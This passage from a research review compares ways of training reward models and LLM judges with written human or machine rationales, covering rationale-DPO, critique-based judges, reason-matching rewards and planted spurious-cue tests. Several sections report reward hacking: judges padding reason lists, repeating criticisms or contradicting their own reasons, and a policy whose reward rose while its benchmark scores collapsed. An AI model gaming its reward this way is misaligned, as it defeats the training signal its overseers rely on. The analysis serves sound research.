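However, the advantage did not last in every model. After training, Mistral-7B-v0.1 had a win rate against DPO of 60% to 63% with general rationales, depending on γ, and 60% to 66% with detailed ones. Mistral-7B-Instruct had 55% to 62% with general rationales and 56% to 60% with detailed ones. Only Zephyr-7B-Beta clearly did better with general rationales, which gave it 55% to 58%, while detailed ones left it level with DPO.

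A general rationale is not necessarily short. In a printed example about which organs secrete certain hormones, the general rationale has 46 words and the detailed one has 88. None of these experiments trained a model on three-word rationales. The comparison supports naming a recurring quality, which either a short or a long note can do.

The printed examples also suggest a less flattering reason why models learned faster from general rationales. All three examples criticize the rejected response for including too much, either an explanation nobody asked for or unnecessary detail. A model that learns to write such criticism also learns to favor brevity, which GPT-4o was instructed to reward. Three examples out of 12,000 are weak evidence, but it would be easy to count how often the rationales mention length.

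In the hormone example, the two rationales also contradict each other. According to the general rationale, the preferred response simply names the kidneys and the rejected one goes into excessive detail. According to the detailed rationale, the preferred response is the detailed explanation and the rejected one fails to specify the hormones. Both describe the same pair of responses, so at least one must be false. Yet both kinds of rationale usually improved the win rate, so it is unclear how much this method depends on the reasons being true.

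### Shuffled and reversed rationales

Just and colleagues ran two controls to answer that question. In one, they shuffled the detailed rationales so that each pair got an explanation written for another pair. A model trained on these won less than 1% of comparisons against a model trained on the original rationales. In the other, they rewrote the general rationales to mean the opposite. That model won 10% of its comparisons and lost 87%.

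The controls show that the content of the rationales matters, but the first result is too extreme to show that good reasons help. If shuffled rationales had simply failed to inform the model, it should have ended up about as good as plain DPO, which wins roughly 40% of comparisons against rationale-DPO. Its win rate was below 1%, which means that the shuffled text did serious damage. This is not very surprising, because the model spent much of its training learning to write an unrelated paragraph after a prompt and two responses.

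The reversed rationales are on topic but contain praise for the wrong qualities, so they come closer to testing whether the model learns from the claims in a rationale. Their poor result is the best evidence in the experiment that it does. However, the damage could come from a conflict within the loss, because describing the chosen response as worse contradicts the label in the first term.

The experiment needs a control in which the second term trains the model to write text that gives no reasons, such as a neutral description of the two responses or a statement of which one won. If a model trained this way also beat DPO, the gain would come from the extra language training, which may keep a model from drifting into 2,000-character answers. Otherwise, the gain would come from the reasons.

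A robotics experiment shows why such a control is useful. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, the reward model learned from 350 human comparisons of simulated driving clips. Training it to also predict people's reasons, such as "safe clearance", raised the robot's success rate from 66.7% to 73.3%. A simple penalty on large or jumpy rewards, which uses no human reasons, raised it to 75.0%. When the learned reward had twice the weight, reasons raised success from 65.0% to 68.3%, and the penalty raised it to 81.7%. Combining the two did best at the lower weight (78.3%) but not at the higher one (73.3%). Three annotators who compared the robot's paths without knowing which model had produced them liked the paths from the penalty model at least as much as those from the reasons model. The study is small and did not involve language models, but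 the penalty, a generic stabilizer, improved on plain labels at least as much as the reasons did.

One result counts against applying this explanation to rationale-DPO. Just and colleagues also added rationales to ORPO, whose standard loss already includes next-word prediction on the preferred response and so provides some of the stabilizing language training that DPO lacks. The version with rationales still won 55% of comparisons and lost 43%. That margin is narrower than the best ones against DPO, and GPT-4o again judged the comparisons.

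Just and colleagues don't directly measure a reward model. They compare the answers that their models write, and a model can learn to write better answers, for example by learning when to stop, without getting better at telling good answers from bad ones. The score r(y) in the DPO formula could serve as a reward model, and a researcher could check how often it ranks held-out pairs correctly with and without rationales. The results conflict less with those of HelpSteer2-Preference than they seem to, because HelpSteer2-Preference tests how well a model chooses between answers. The two experiments also use different losses. The prose outweighs the label in HelpSteer2-Preference's loss, whereas Rationale-DPO keeps the label separate and is compared against a baseline with an obvious fault. Only HelpSteer2-Preference uses reasons written by humans.

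### Reasons that the model writes for itself

If written reasons help mainly by giving a model practice in assessing text, people may not have to supply them. In *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct write ten critiques of every response in a preference pair, each with a score from 1 to 10. They kept a pair only if the preferred response had the higher average score. The same model then either summarized the critiques or rated them so that only the two best were kept.

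The reward model learns both to write the critiques and to turn a response and its critique into a single number. Yu and colleagues combine the two tasks in one loss:

loss = w · (critique loss) + (1 − w) · (Bradley-Terry loss)

In the first of two passes through the data, w is 1 and the model trains only on writing. In the second, w falls steadily from 1 to 0.1, so training gradually shifts towards the human label. Keeping w constant or learning the label first worked less well. This fits the finding about Align that rationales must not crowd out the label.

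The version that rates its critiques scored 90.5 on RewardBench. A scalar model trained on the same preference pairs scored 86.4, and two earlier methods that also use machine-written critiques scored 87.3 and 87.6. Averaging the rewards over 32 critiques per response raised the score to 91.0. A tenth of the labelled data was enough to beat the standard scalar model.

The largest gain was about ten points, in the category the results table labels Safety. But HelpSteer2-Preference reports the Safety and Reasoning scores the other way round for the models that appear in both papers, so the gain may have been in Reasoning. If so, it contrasts sharply with the effect of human justifications, which made the judge worse at Reasoning.

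Yu and colleagues also tested the models on three datasets outside the training distribution. These tests are the most direct evidence here on generalization. On CrossEval, which tests combinations of skills, average accuracy rose from 70.1% to 74.7%. The gains on QA Feedback (58.3% to 60.2%) and SHP (65.1% to 66.2%) were smaller.

These critiques contain no new information about why a person preferred one response. The only human contribution is the label, which is used to decide which pairs to keep. For the museum sentences, the model might write that A is promotional or that A is wordy. Either critique could come with a low score for A and pass the filter, so the filter can't distinguish the tone model from the length model any better than the label can. Yu and colleagues' gains must come from knowledge the language model already had, from the computation it does while writing before it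 gives a score, and from the removal of doubtful pairs. Performance was poor without the filter, particularly on Chat-Hard.

The strength of the baseline matters too. The scalar baseline scored 86.4, well below the 92.7 that Wang, Bukharin and colleagues got from a scalar model with the same base model and fewer than 7,000 carefully collected pairs. Critiques improved a mediocre reward model, but good labels and numerical ratings of preference strength raised scores more without any text. *GRAM-R²* also supports the value of labels without text, although its method is built on machine-written rationales. In its ablations, rationales were essential to the method's results, but first training on labelled pairs without rationales still added a significant gain.

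Yu and colleagues did not compare their critiques with human ones, so human reasons may have done better in the same experiment. But self-written critiques are a harder baseline for edit summaries to beat than the label alone, because a model can generate a fluent paragraph about every pair in a dataset with some computing time. To improve on those critiques, a summary like "ce" or "Rm promo wording" has to add information that the model would not have generated itself, which the second might do.

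No direct replication of HelpSteer2-Preference's comparison or of rationale-DPO seems to exist as of late 2026. Work on other kinds of reasoning suggests that training a model to imitate written reasons is a weak way to use them. *CEDAR-GRPO* (2026) studies abductive reasoning, or finding the best explanation for a set of observations. It compares a model trained to imitate fixed, machine-written rationales with one that tries out its own reasoning and is rewarded for the outcome. The second model did better on every held-out task with one base model and on 9 of 11 with another. Judges can also learn from rewards for their own reasoning. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, judges rewarded for both the right verdict and matching human reasons beat judges rewarded only for the right verdict.

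## Experiments that reward a judge for giving the human's reasons

A judge that learns to imitate annotators' justifications has to learn their wording as well as their reasons. With reinforcement learning, the judge can instead write its assessment in its own words and earn a larger reward if its reasons match the human's. Three groups published versions of this method in January and February 2026, and a fourth followed in October. All four took their human reasons from HelpSteer3, a dataset in which three evaluators comment on each pair.

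In most of these experiments, the judge writes eight assessments of each pair during training. Each assessment gets a reward, and the training step makes those with above-average rewards more likely. If all eight verdicts are right, a judge rewarded only for its verdicts learns nothing from the pair, because the rewards are equal. A reward for reasons can still distinguish careful assessments from those that were right by luck. Some of the gain may come simply from these extra differences in reward.

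### Lists of checkable reasons

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, from Alibaba's Qwen team, begins by using GPT-5 to turn evaluators' comments into lists of separate reasons. The researchers gave GPT-5 the prompt, both responses and the comments of all three evaluators. GPT-5 had to tie each reason to something specific in a response, merge duplicates, discard vague remarks and contradictions, and keep only points about problems and errors. It could use details from the responses to make a remark more concrete, but it could not add criticisms of its own.

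In one pair, both replies answer a user who believed that Margaret Thatcher had hypnotized a minister. GPT-5 kept three criticisms of the losing reply: it suggested without evidence that Geoffrey Howe may have called himself "mesmerized", never rejected the user's premise, and digressed into the difference between metaphor and literal speech. GPT-5 discarded an evaluator's remark that the other reply was better because it was "less subjective".

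The benchmark for rationale consistency has 250 pairs of responses from each of four domains, with an average of 4.4 human reasons per pair. The Qwen team removed pairs with fewer than three reasons or more than seven, because such lists often came from poor feedback. A judge has to name the better response and list five reasons in order of importance. Another language model then scores from 0 to 1 how well the judge's reasons cover each human reason. Each of the judge's reasons can match only one human reason, so one broad remark can't count for several. The rationale consistency for a pair is the highest total score from this matching, divided by the number of human reasons.

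In one example, a user asks for advertisements for something called Tips, with the message that playing your game in advance relieves stress and with a "count limit" of 100. Response A offers four slogans with hashtags. Response B offers three labelled options with emojis. The evaluators preferred B, and their list has four reasons:

- A leaves out the product name, Tips.
- A uses hashtags, which are unsuitable for advertisements.
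- A exceeds 100 characters if the hashtags count.
- B leaves out the idea of playing in advance.

The third reason takes some checking. A's last slogan has 95 characters without its hashtags and 120 with them. The fourth reason counts against the winner.

OpenAI's models o3 and o3-mini both chose B, so a test of verdicts alone would give them both full marks. o3 wrote that A breaks the limit and never names the product, and it conceded that B omits the wording about playing in advance. These points match three of the four human reasons. o3-mini wrote that B's heading describes the ads as "Under 100 Characters", that its emojis are appealing, and that it labels each option clearly. None of these match the human reasons. The first comes close, but o3-mini relied on the heading and didn't check the length of the slogans.

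Across the benchmark, o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% below o3's, although their verdicts were about equally accurate. The best of the 19 models scored about 0.4, which is hard to interpret without knowing how many of one person's reasons another person would give. The comparison between models is more reliable, because using a different language model for the matching barely changed the scores, and the ranking was similar (a rank correlation of 0.85) on 207 creative-writing pairs with different annotators.

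### From a match score to a reward

For training, the Qwen team uses a score that also depends on the order of the reasons:

rationale reward = (sum of the precision at each matching position) / (number of human reasons)

The precision at position k is the share of the judge's first k reasons that match a human reason. Suppose a judge lists five reasons, and three of them match a human list of four. If the matches are in positions 1, 2 and 4, the reward is (1 + 1 + 3/4) / 4, or 0.69. If they are in positions 3, 4 and 5, it is (1/3 + 2/4 + 3/5) / 4, or 0.36. The judge then receives the product:

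final reward = rationale reward × outcome reward

The outcome reward is the usual 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. The judge gets no reward overall unless its verdict is right and it gives a reason that matches the human's.

The team also tried rewarding the reasons alone, and the judge began to give verdicts that contradicted its own reasons. This is unsurprising, because the reward no longer trained the judge to get the verdict right. Even a good list of faults doesn't determine the verdict, since it can include faults of both responses, as the advertisement example shows. Wang, Wang and colleagues, in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, tested a milder version. They kept the reward for the verdict but also rewarded reasons that matched the human's when the verdict was wrong. Average accuracy fell from 63.4% to 62.8%, and late in training the match with human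 critiques stopped improving.

A judge can exploit the Qwen team's formula by adding extra reasons to the end of its list, because they carry no penalty and may match a human reason. The team did not limit the number of reasons during training. Wang, Wang and colleagues had a similar problem when they rewarded a judge for the share of human reasons it covered. The judge learned to write too many criticisms, which raised its reward but lowered its benchmark accuracy.

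### Verdicts and later training

The Qwen team trained two sizes of judge on the same data, changing only the reward. The scores are percentages of correct verdicts.

| Judge | Reward | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Verdict only | 83.6 | 70.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | Verdict × reasons | 86.7 | 79.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Verdict only | 84.9 | 75.7 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Verdict × reasons | 87.1 | 82.0 |

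JudgeBench has only 350 pairs, so the larger judge's gain of 6.3 points amounts to 22 pairs. Its largest gain was in code, from 76.2% to 95.2%, or 8 of 42 pairs. In mathematics, it did not improve on either benchmark. Human reasons may help mainly in the subjects they cover. HelpSteer3 includes comments on code, whereas the judge in HelpSteer2-Preference learned from comments on general conversation and got worse at mathematics and programming.

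The team then used the two larger judges to train a language model by RLHF. On the creative-writing part of the benchmark Arena Hard v2, the model scored 41.1% before this training, 62.0% after training with the outcome-only judge, and 69.1% after training with the judge rewarded for reasons. On the benchmark's hard prompts, the two judges led to scores of 19.1% and 21.2%, with overlapping confidence intervals. The team suggests that creative prompts often contain requirements, such as word limits, that a careless judge doesn't check. A language model trained with such a judge can ignore these requirements and still earn a high reward.

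### The decay of reasons under outcome-only training

Outcome-only training can make a judge's reasons worse while its verdicts improve. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, the judge's rationale consistency fell from 0.25 to 0.21 after outcome-only training, but reached 0.37 when training also rewarded its reasons. The reward for verdicts followed almost the same course in both runs, so a developer tracking only that reward would have missed the decline.

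The researchers also had DeepSeek-R1 label the flaws in each reason. The share of reasons that praised one response without comparing it with the other rose from 18% before training to 62% after outcome-only training. The share that discussed only style also rose. This is probably because checking a detail such as a slogan's length takes effort and rarely changes the verdict, while a remark such as "Response B is more detailed" is easy to write and earns the same reward whenever the verdict is right.

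With the reward for reasons, one-sided praise fell to 0.05%. This may exaggerate the improvement. GPT-5 kept only faults in the reference lists, so praise could never match them, and a judge could simply reword "B is more detailed" as "A lacks detail". The rise in rationale consistency is better evidence, because the judge had to find the right faults.

That rise hardly carried over to a new domain. On the creative-writing pairs, rationale consistency was 0.24 before training and 0.25 after training with the reward for reasons, while outcome-only training lowered it to 0.17. Outside HelpSteer3, the reward mostly kept consistency from falling. That could still be enough to explain the gain in creative writing after RLHF, since the judge used for comparison was one whose consistency had fallen.

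Wang, Wang and colleagues found a similar difference in vocabulary. Their outcome-only judge used 1,633 different adjectives and verbs in its critiques, while the judge rewarded for giving the human's reasons used 4,436. The outcome-only judge more often used words like "comprehensive" and "clear", and the other judge more often used "incorrect" and "unrelated".

### R-Align and the link to downstream performance

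*R-Align* measures the same problem by the rate of spurious correctness, which is the share of a judge's correct verdicts whose reasons are wrong. It also uses a fidelity score, the share of all pairs on which both the verdict and the reasons are right.

The researchers wanted to explain why two judges with similar accuracy had very different effects. On HelpSteer3, RRM-32B was right on 74.7% of pairs and Qwen3-14B on 74.1%. The researchers used each judge to train the same language model. The model trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving. When RRM-32B was the judge, the model's reward kept rising but its benchmark scores collapsed. The rate of spurious correctness was 59.0% for RRM-32B and 40.0% for Qwen3-14B.

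R-Align trains a judge with a reward of 1 if both its verdict and its reasons pass, and 0 otherwise. For Qwen3-14B on HelpSteer3, outcome-only training raised spurious correctness from 40.0% to 46.9%, while R-Align lowered it to 29.2%. For the smaller Qwen3-8B, outcome-only training barely changed the rate, from 45.8% to 44.6%, while R-Align lowered it to 34.6%.

R-Align improved the judges' verdicts much less than their reasons. Compared with outcome-only training, it raised the larger judge's accuracy from 75.5% to 76.3% on HelpSteer3 and from 88.1% to 92.0% on RewardBench 2, but accuracy on PPE-Preference stayed at 65.7%. The smaller judge's accuracy changed by less than one percentage point on all three benchmarks.

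The researchers also used these judges to train a language model and tested it on eight benchmarks. With the larger judge, its average score was 59.1% when the judge was untrained, 59.4% after outcome-only training, and 61.7% after R-Align training. With the smaller judge, the scores were 58.1%, 57.6%, and 59.7%, so outcome-only training made the smaller judge slightly less useful.

*R-Align* reports that a judge's fidelity score on HelpSteer3 has a correlation of 0.947 with the performance of the language model it trains, compared with only 0.366 for ordinary accuracy. However, these correlations are based on very few judges. Across the six in the paper's table of downstream results, the correlations are 0.90 for fidelity (95% confidence interval about 0.3 to 0.99) and 0.81 for accuracy (about 0 to 0.98). The published gap seems to depend largely on RRM-32B, which the published calculation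 also included. RRM-32B shows that training with an accurate judge can still produce a poor language model, but one such judge cannot establish how well fidelity predicts performance in general.

A more serious problem is that Gemini-3-Pro both wrote the reference reasons and decided whether each judge's reasons matched them. Its own rate of spurious correctness on HelpSteer3 was 5.6%, about half that of the next-best model. PPE-Preference has no human comments, so Gemini invented the reference reasons after seeing which response had won, and the measure there shows how closely a judge's reasoning resembles Gemini's. On that benchmark, Gemini chose the preferred response less often than Qwen3-14B (62.7% against 65.2%), but its rate of spurious correctness was 1.6%, against 36.9% for Qwen3-14B.

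The same applies to training. Gemini summarized the evaluators' comments for the HelpSteer3 pairs and generated the reasons itself for all other pairs. A judge rewarded for matching these references is learning from a stronger model, and this distillation could explain the gain even if the human comments contributed nothing. The training runs used a different model, GPT-OSS-120B, to check for matches, but the references still came from Gemini. The researchers compared Gemini's matching decisions with those of human annotators on 53 cases and found good agreement (an F1 score of 0.90, where 1 is perfect), but this comparison didn't test the references themselves.

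R-Align acknowledges that a preference can have several valid reasons. It responds that the strongest models seldom fail the check, which suggests that good judges converge on the same reasons. But these models might agree with Gemini because developers train strong models in similar ways. A better test would use the same pairs to train two judges, one to match the human comments and the other to match reasons Gemini wrote from the label alone.

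### Extending human critiques to other pairs

Wang, Wang and colleagues used the human comments with the least rewriting. GPT-5-mini compares the main arguments in the judge's critique with those in the human's and computes an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the judge's arguments that match the human's) and recall (the share of the human's arguments that the judge gives). A correct verdict earns the usual reward of 1, plus a bonus if the F1 score is above 0.5.

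In a small preliminary test, language models judged critiques more accurately when they could compare them with human ones. The researchers labelled 49 machine-written critiques as sound or flawed, then had the models try to reproduce the labels. GPT-5-mini was right 49% of the time, about chance, when it assessed the critiques directly, and 86% of the time when it compared them with the human critiques. For the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were 73% and 92%. A human critique allows a weaker model to recognize an error it would not have found alone. If this holds beyond 49 cases, it is a good argument for collecting human reasons.

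Only 36,255 of the 164,062 training pairs had human critiques, all from HelpSteer3. For the rest, the researchers trained another model, MetaRM, to predict the reward from the two responses and the judge's critique. They kept updating MetaRM on the human-critiqued pairs during training because its predictions became less accurate as the judge's writing changed.

This extension was necessary. In a preliminary experiment on HelpSteer3 alone, Wang, Wang and colleagues rewarded the judge's reasons on half of the pairs and only its verdicts on the other half. That judge did worse than one rewarded only for verdicts on every pair, which they attribute to the inconsistent rewards. When MetaRM supplied the missing rewards for reasons, the judge did about as well as one trained with human critiques for every pair.

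The main experiment gave a modest gain in accuracy. Across seven benchmarks, the smaller judge, with 7 billion parameters, averaged 63.4% with the reward for reasons and 61.6% without it. (The paper gives the first average as 64.8%, but its seven scores average 63.4%.) The effect on later training was larger. A language model trained with the reasons-rewarded version of this judge won 52% of comparisons against one trained with the outcome-only version and lost 39%, while writing shorter answers. The Qwen team's creative-writing result shows a similar pattern. Good reasons may matter more when a language model is being optimized against a judge, because the model learns to exploit weaknesses in the judge that ordinary test pairs do not expose.

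Late in a long run, the judge also began to exploit the reward by repeating the same criticism many times. The researchers then gave any repetitive critique a score of zero.

### Turning critiques into criteria

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, train two helper models alongside the judge. The first reads the prompt and both responses and writes one to five points that a good assessment should make. For the museum sentences, these might include "Version A uses promotional wording" and "Version B cites a source". The second marks each point as matched, missing or incorrect in the judge's assessment. With m matched points, u missing and e incorrect, the score is:

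score = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

If an assessment matches two points, misses one and gets one wrong, its score is 4/7, or 0.57. Leaving out the point it got wrong would have raised the score to 4/6, or 0.67. As in Wang, Wang and colleagues' method, only a right verdict can earn a bonus, but here the bonus is proportional to the score.

The first helper starts by learning from 12,000 HelpSteer3 pairs, for which the language model Qwen3.7-Max has converted the human critiques into points. It then learns from 48,000 pairs that have only labels, where it earns a higher reward if assessments with the right verdict score better on its points than assessments with the wrong one. The points therefore start as human reasons and gradually adapt to the labels. If all eight verdicts are wrong, the judge revises one assessment using the marked list of points, without seeing the right answer, and training uses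 the revision if its verdict is right.

Across seven benchmarks, a judge built on Qwen3-4B averaged 69.2% accuracy with this method, compared with 65.9% with outcome-only training. For a judge built on Gemma3-12B, the averages were 70.3% and 67.4%.

Li and colleagues also re-ran the earlier methods on the same base models. The Qwen team's method scored 65.9% and 66.6%, no better than outcome-only training. Its nearly equal accuracy is still respectable, because it can only use pairs with human critiques and so had 12,000 pairs instead of 60,000. Wang, Wang and colleagues' method used all 60,000 and scored 66.3% and 67.2%, 0.3 points above outcome-only training in one case and 0.2 below it in the other. The gain almost disappeared in this re-run, which is the nearest thing to an independent replication, though researchers rarely tune a rival method as carefully as their own.

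Experiments that removed parts of EnGRICH suggest why human critiques alone weren't enough. When the first helper stopped learning after the human-critiqued pairs, the Gemma judge's average fell to 66.7%, below outcome-only training. Criteria from HelpSteer3 apparently did not suit the other data until the labels had corrected them. When Li and colleagues used the criteria only on the 12,000 human-critiqued pairs, the average was 67.4%, the same as with outcome-only training. Rewarding reasons on only some of the pairs also brought no benefit in Wang, Wang and colleagues' preliminary experiment.

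### How much human text each method needs

The gains in this table are in percentage points over outcome-only training. Where two gains are listed, the first is for the smaller judge. The studies used different benchmarks, so their gains are only roughly comparable.

| Method | Pairs with human comments | Pairs with only a label | Source of the reference reasons | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
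| *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* | All of HelpSteer3 | None | GPT-5, from the comments | 6.1 and 4.3 |
| *R-Align* | HelpSteer3 | Several other datasets | Gemini-3-Pro, from the comments or the label | 0.2 and 1.6 |
| Wang, Wang and colleagues | 36,255 | 127,807 | The comments themselves | 1.9 |
| Li and colleagues | 12,000 | 48,000 | Qwen3.7-Max, from the comments | 3.3 and 2.9 |

The Qwen team's method needs human comments on every training pair. R-Align could run without human comments, since Gemini can generate a reason for each label. The other two methods need comments on about a fifth of the pairs.

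Li and colleagues come closest to measuring the effect of the amount of human text. They kept all 60,000 labels and used 0, 3,000, 6,000 or 12,000 human critiques. The judge's accuracy and the quality of its critiques improved as the number rose, and even 3,000 helped. But each additional critique also came with points written by Qwen3.7-Max, a much stronger model than the judge. Isolating the human contribution would require a comparison in which Qwen3.7-Max writes points for the same pairs without seeing the critiques.

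Wang, Wang and colleagues' experiment is the cleanest test of human text, because the judge's bonus on HelpSteer3 depended on the evaluators' own arguments. However, its gain of 1.9 points nearly vanished when another group repeated the experiment.

### When the reference is an edit summary

An edit summary would give these methods much less information than the comments of three evaluators. The Qwen team instructed GPT-5 to return an empty list if the comments contained nothing specific, so their pipeline would discard "tweaks" and probably "ce". It could turn "rm promo wording" into a usable reason, such as "Version A uses promotional words like 'world-renowned' and 'stunning'". This reason has the right form, since the summary names a fault in the losing version. But it is only one reason, and the benchmark required at least three.

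A reference with a single reason also distorts the rewards. Suppose a judge prefers version B of the museum sentence because it cites a source, gives a figure and has a neutral tone, in that order. All three reasons are good, but only the last matches the summary. Under the Qwen team's formula, the judge earns 1/3. If it had left out tone, it would have earned 0, the same as for choosing the wrong version. Under Wang, Wang and colleagues' method, its precision of 1/3 and recall of 1 give an F1 score of exactly 0.5, which earns no bonus. Dropping the reason about the figure would raise the score to 0.67 and earn the bonus, so the judge would learn to give fewer good reasons.

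The harm from uninformative summaries would depend on how the rewards are combined. If a program kept "tweaks" as a reference, hardly any assessment would match it. Multiplying the reward for the verdict by the reward for matching the reference would then give about zero whether the verdict was right or wrong, so the judge would learn nothing from the pair, including its label. R-Align's all-or-nothing reward has the same weakness. Adding a bonus for matching to the verdict reward is safer, because a right verdict still earns 1.

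EnGRICH's design suits edit histories best because it can treat an edit with a useless summary as a pair with only a label. A program would need to find informative summaries for perhaps a fifth of the edits and could ignore the other summaries. But the first helper learns from the references how many points to write. If most references contained a single point, it would probably learn to write one point per pair, and only its later training on labels could teach it that an edit may have improved the text in several ways.

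## Experiments with known spurious features

A judge model that gives better reasons can still favour longer answers, and ordinary test pairs may not reveal this bias. To measure how much a model relies on a shortcut like this, researchers need to know the shortcut in advance. They can create one by selecting or rewriting training examples so that a feature such as length always goes with one label, or they can use one that earlier work found in a dataset. They then test the model on examples where the shortcut leads to the wrong answer.

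### Text classifiers that write explanations

Researchers ran such tests on text classifiers before they ran them on reward models. In *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Ross, Peters and Marasović (2022) trained six language models with 140 to 774 million parameters on two tasks. One task is to decide whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. The usual training data contain shortcuts. A second sentence containing "nobody" tends to contradict the first, and one that repeats most of the first sentence's words tends to follow from it. The other task is to answer multiple-choice commonsense questions. Some models learned only the answers, while others also learned to write a human's rationale after each answer.

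With 1,000 training examples of the sentence task, rationales raised the overall accuracy of one model, BART-large, by 1.1 points. On hard examples, where the shortcuts point to a wrong answer, the gain was 2.0 points (standard error 0.9). With larger training sets of up to 100,000 examples, rationales lowered accuracy on the hard examples for the smaller BART model and both GPT-2 models. Results for two T5 models were mixed. On the common-sense questions, most gains on hard examples were no larger than the standard error.

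The content of the rationales mattered. When Ross and colleagues gave BART-large rationales written for other examples, its accuracy on the hard examples fell by 2.5 points instead of rising. On the common-sense questions, reasons why the right answer is right raised accuracy on hard examples by 2.2 points, but reasons why the other answers are wrong lowered it by 3.7 points. This is a little worrying for edit summaries, since "rm promo wording" is a reason against the losing text. But each question had four wrong answers, the models were small, and the standard errors were between one and two points.

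Ludan, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *Explanation-based Finetuning Makes Models More Robust to Spurious Cues*, got a more encouraging result with much larger models, up to the 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3. They planted each shortcut by choosing which examples to include. To make length a cue for offensiveness, for example, they chose 500 offensive posts longer than the median and 500 inoffensive posts that were not. The other cues were a first verb in the present tense, a plural first noun, and membership in a cluster of similar texts. They used human-written explanations to train the models to write an explanation before the label, then tested them on examples with no planted cue. The table shows GPT-3's accuracy, with the planted-cue results averaged over all four cues.

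| Task | Labels only, no cue | Labels only, planted cue | Explanations, no cue | Explanations, planted cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this claim true? | 84.2 | 69.1 | 85.0 | 79.1 |
| Does this sentence follow from that one? | 91.6 | 71.4 | 89.2 | 84.4 |
| Is this post offensive? | 79.0 | 67.9 | 75.0 | 70.4 |
| Which of these sentences makes more sense? | 97.0 | 91.9 | 95.6 | 91.7 |

Explanations cut the average loss of accuracy by 9.1 points on the first task, 15.4 on the second, 6.5 on the third and 1.2 on the last. The last task is the most like a reward model's, and it gained the least, but the model hardly used the planted cues there. The length cue in that task was the length of the whole input, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when the longer of two texts usually wins.

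Length was the hardest cue to overcome. Averaged over the four tasks, it still lowered the explaining model's accuracy by about 11 points, while no other cue lowered it by more than 4. With the length cue planted in the posts, the model trained on labels alone was right 50.4% of the time, about chance, and the explaining model 53.4%.

Explanations that GPT-3 wrote when given ten human examples and the correct label produced gains of 8.3 and 10.1 points on the first two tasks, compared with 10.0 and 13.1 for human explanations. Even irrelevant explanations, taken from other examples with the same label, produced a gain of 2.9 points, compared with 10.3 for the correct ones.

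Some of the benefit may therefore come from a side effect of the extra writing, such as keeping the model close to its original state. Chew, Lin and colleagues kept a model close to its original state without using any explanations in *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis* (2023). They selected Amazon reviews so that "movie" appeared only in negative ones. After ordinary training, the model's internal representation of "movie" had moved close to those of words like "disappointing" and "flawed". A penalty on changes to the pretrained model prevented most of this shift, and the classifier became almost as accurate on ordinary reviews as on the biased ones.

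### How both results can hold

Ross and colleagues found harm mainly with large training sets, while Ludan and colleagues trained on only 1,000 examples, so the two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Their shortcuts also differed in strength. If a planted cue has no exceptions, the labels can't correct a model that relies on it. Natural shortcuts have exceptions, and a set of 100,000 examples contains many of them, so the model may learn what it needs from the labels alone. In that case, writing explanations takes up some of the training effort and adds little.

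Ludan and colleagues' own results support this. When they varied the strength of one cue in one dataset, explanations helped only if the correlation between the cue and the label was above about 0.8. Without a planted cue, explanations lowered the average accuracy of the smallest GPT-3 model (2.7 billion parameters) by 13.2 points and that of the largest by only 1.75. Ross and colleagues' models were all smaller than that smallest GPT-3 model, and they wrote the rationale after the answer, so it could not influence the answer.

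In a preference dataset that shows its pairs in random order, a shortcut that picks the preferred text with probability p has a correlation of 2p − 1 with the label, so a correlation of 0.8 requires a shortcut that is right 90% of the time. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites an estimate that a preference for the longer response agrees with about 57% of human labels in two large datasets, a correlation of only 0.14. If the threshold from that single classification task carried over, the ordinary length skew would be too weak for written explanations to help, but still strong enough to do damage, since RLHF greatly amplifies a slight skew.

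### Pointing at the reason

Explanations can also be highlighted regions of an image. In *Machine Learning from Explanations*, Tao and Shokri (2025) trained small image classifiers with such explanations. One task was to distinguish simple drawings of foxes, which had triangular heads, from cats, which had round heads. The explanation was a mask over the tip of the triangle or the arc of the circle. To create a shortcut, they added a square to the top left corner of every training image of a fox and the top right corner of every training image of a cat. The test images had no squares.

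Without explanations, increasing the training set from 50 to 1,000 images did not help when the squares were a perfect shortcut. Accuracy was 62% with 50 images and 60% with 1,000. When the images had no squares, the same increase raised accuracy from 59% to 84%. With explanations, accuracy on the 1,000 images with squares was 73%, still well below the 90% that the same method reached when the training images had no squares. In a harder task with photographs of two nearly identical bird species, masks over the beaks raised accuracy from 70% to 88%.

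The method alternates between training the whole network on the labels and training a single layer to make its output features more like those of the masked image. An older method that combines both goals in one loss did no better than training on labels alone on the drawings with squares. Tao and Shokri argue that the two goals can conflict. A similar problem may affect reward models that learn from labels and prose through one combined loss.

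### Judges that write their own reasons

Ye, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning LLM-as-a-Judge for Preference Alignment*, ran a planted-bias experiment on reward models. Their judge, Con-J, writes a rationale and then names the better answer. To train it, they had a 7-billion-parameter language model write several judgments of each pair of answers. Those judgments sometimes all reached the same verdict, so for every pair they also told the model to favour each answer in turn and collected one judgment for each. They then used DPO to favour judgments that matched the human label, which is the only human input, over those that did not.

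Ye and colleagues used pairs of answers to mathematics problems, one correct and one incorrect. To create verbosity bias, GPT-4o added a restatement of the preferred answer to its end, making the correct answer longer without adding anything new. To create format bias, it rewrote the preferred answer in plain language and the other in formal language. The researchers varied the share of training pairs with the bias and compared Con-J with a scalar reward model and with a version of Con-J that gives only a verdict. One test set had the bias reversed, so that, for instance, the incorrect answer was the padded one.

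Con-J did better than the scalar model after training on biased data. The verdict-only judge gives a cleaner test of the reasons, because it differs from Con-J only in not writing any. On the reversed test set, it fell significantly behind Con-J once more than 20% of the training pairs had the format bias, or more than 33% had the verbosity bias. On the unmodified test set, the two judges were about equally accurate overall, but this average hid a large difference. After training in which every pair had the verbosity bias, their accuracies were:

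| Judge | Preferred answer is longer | Preferred answer is not longer |
|---|---|---|
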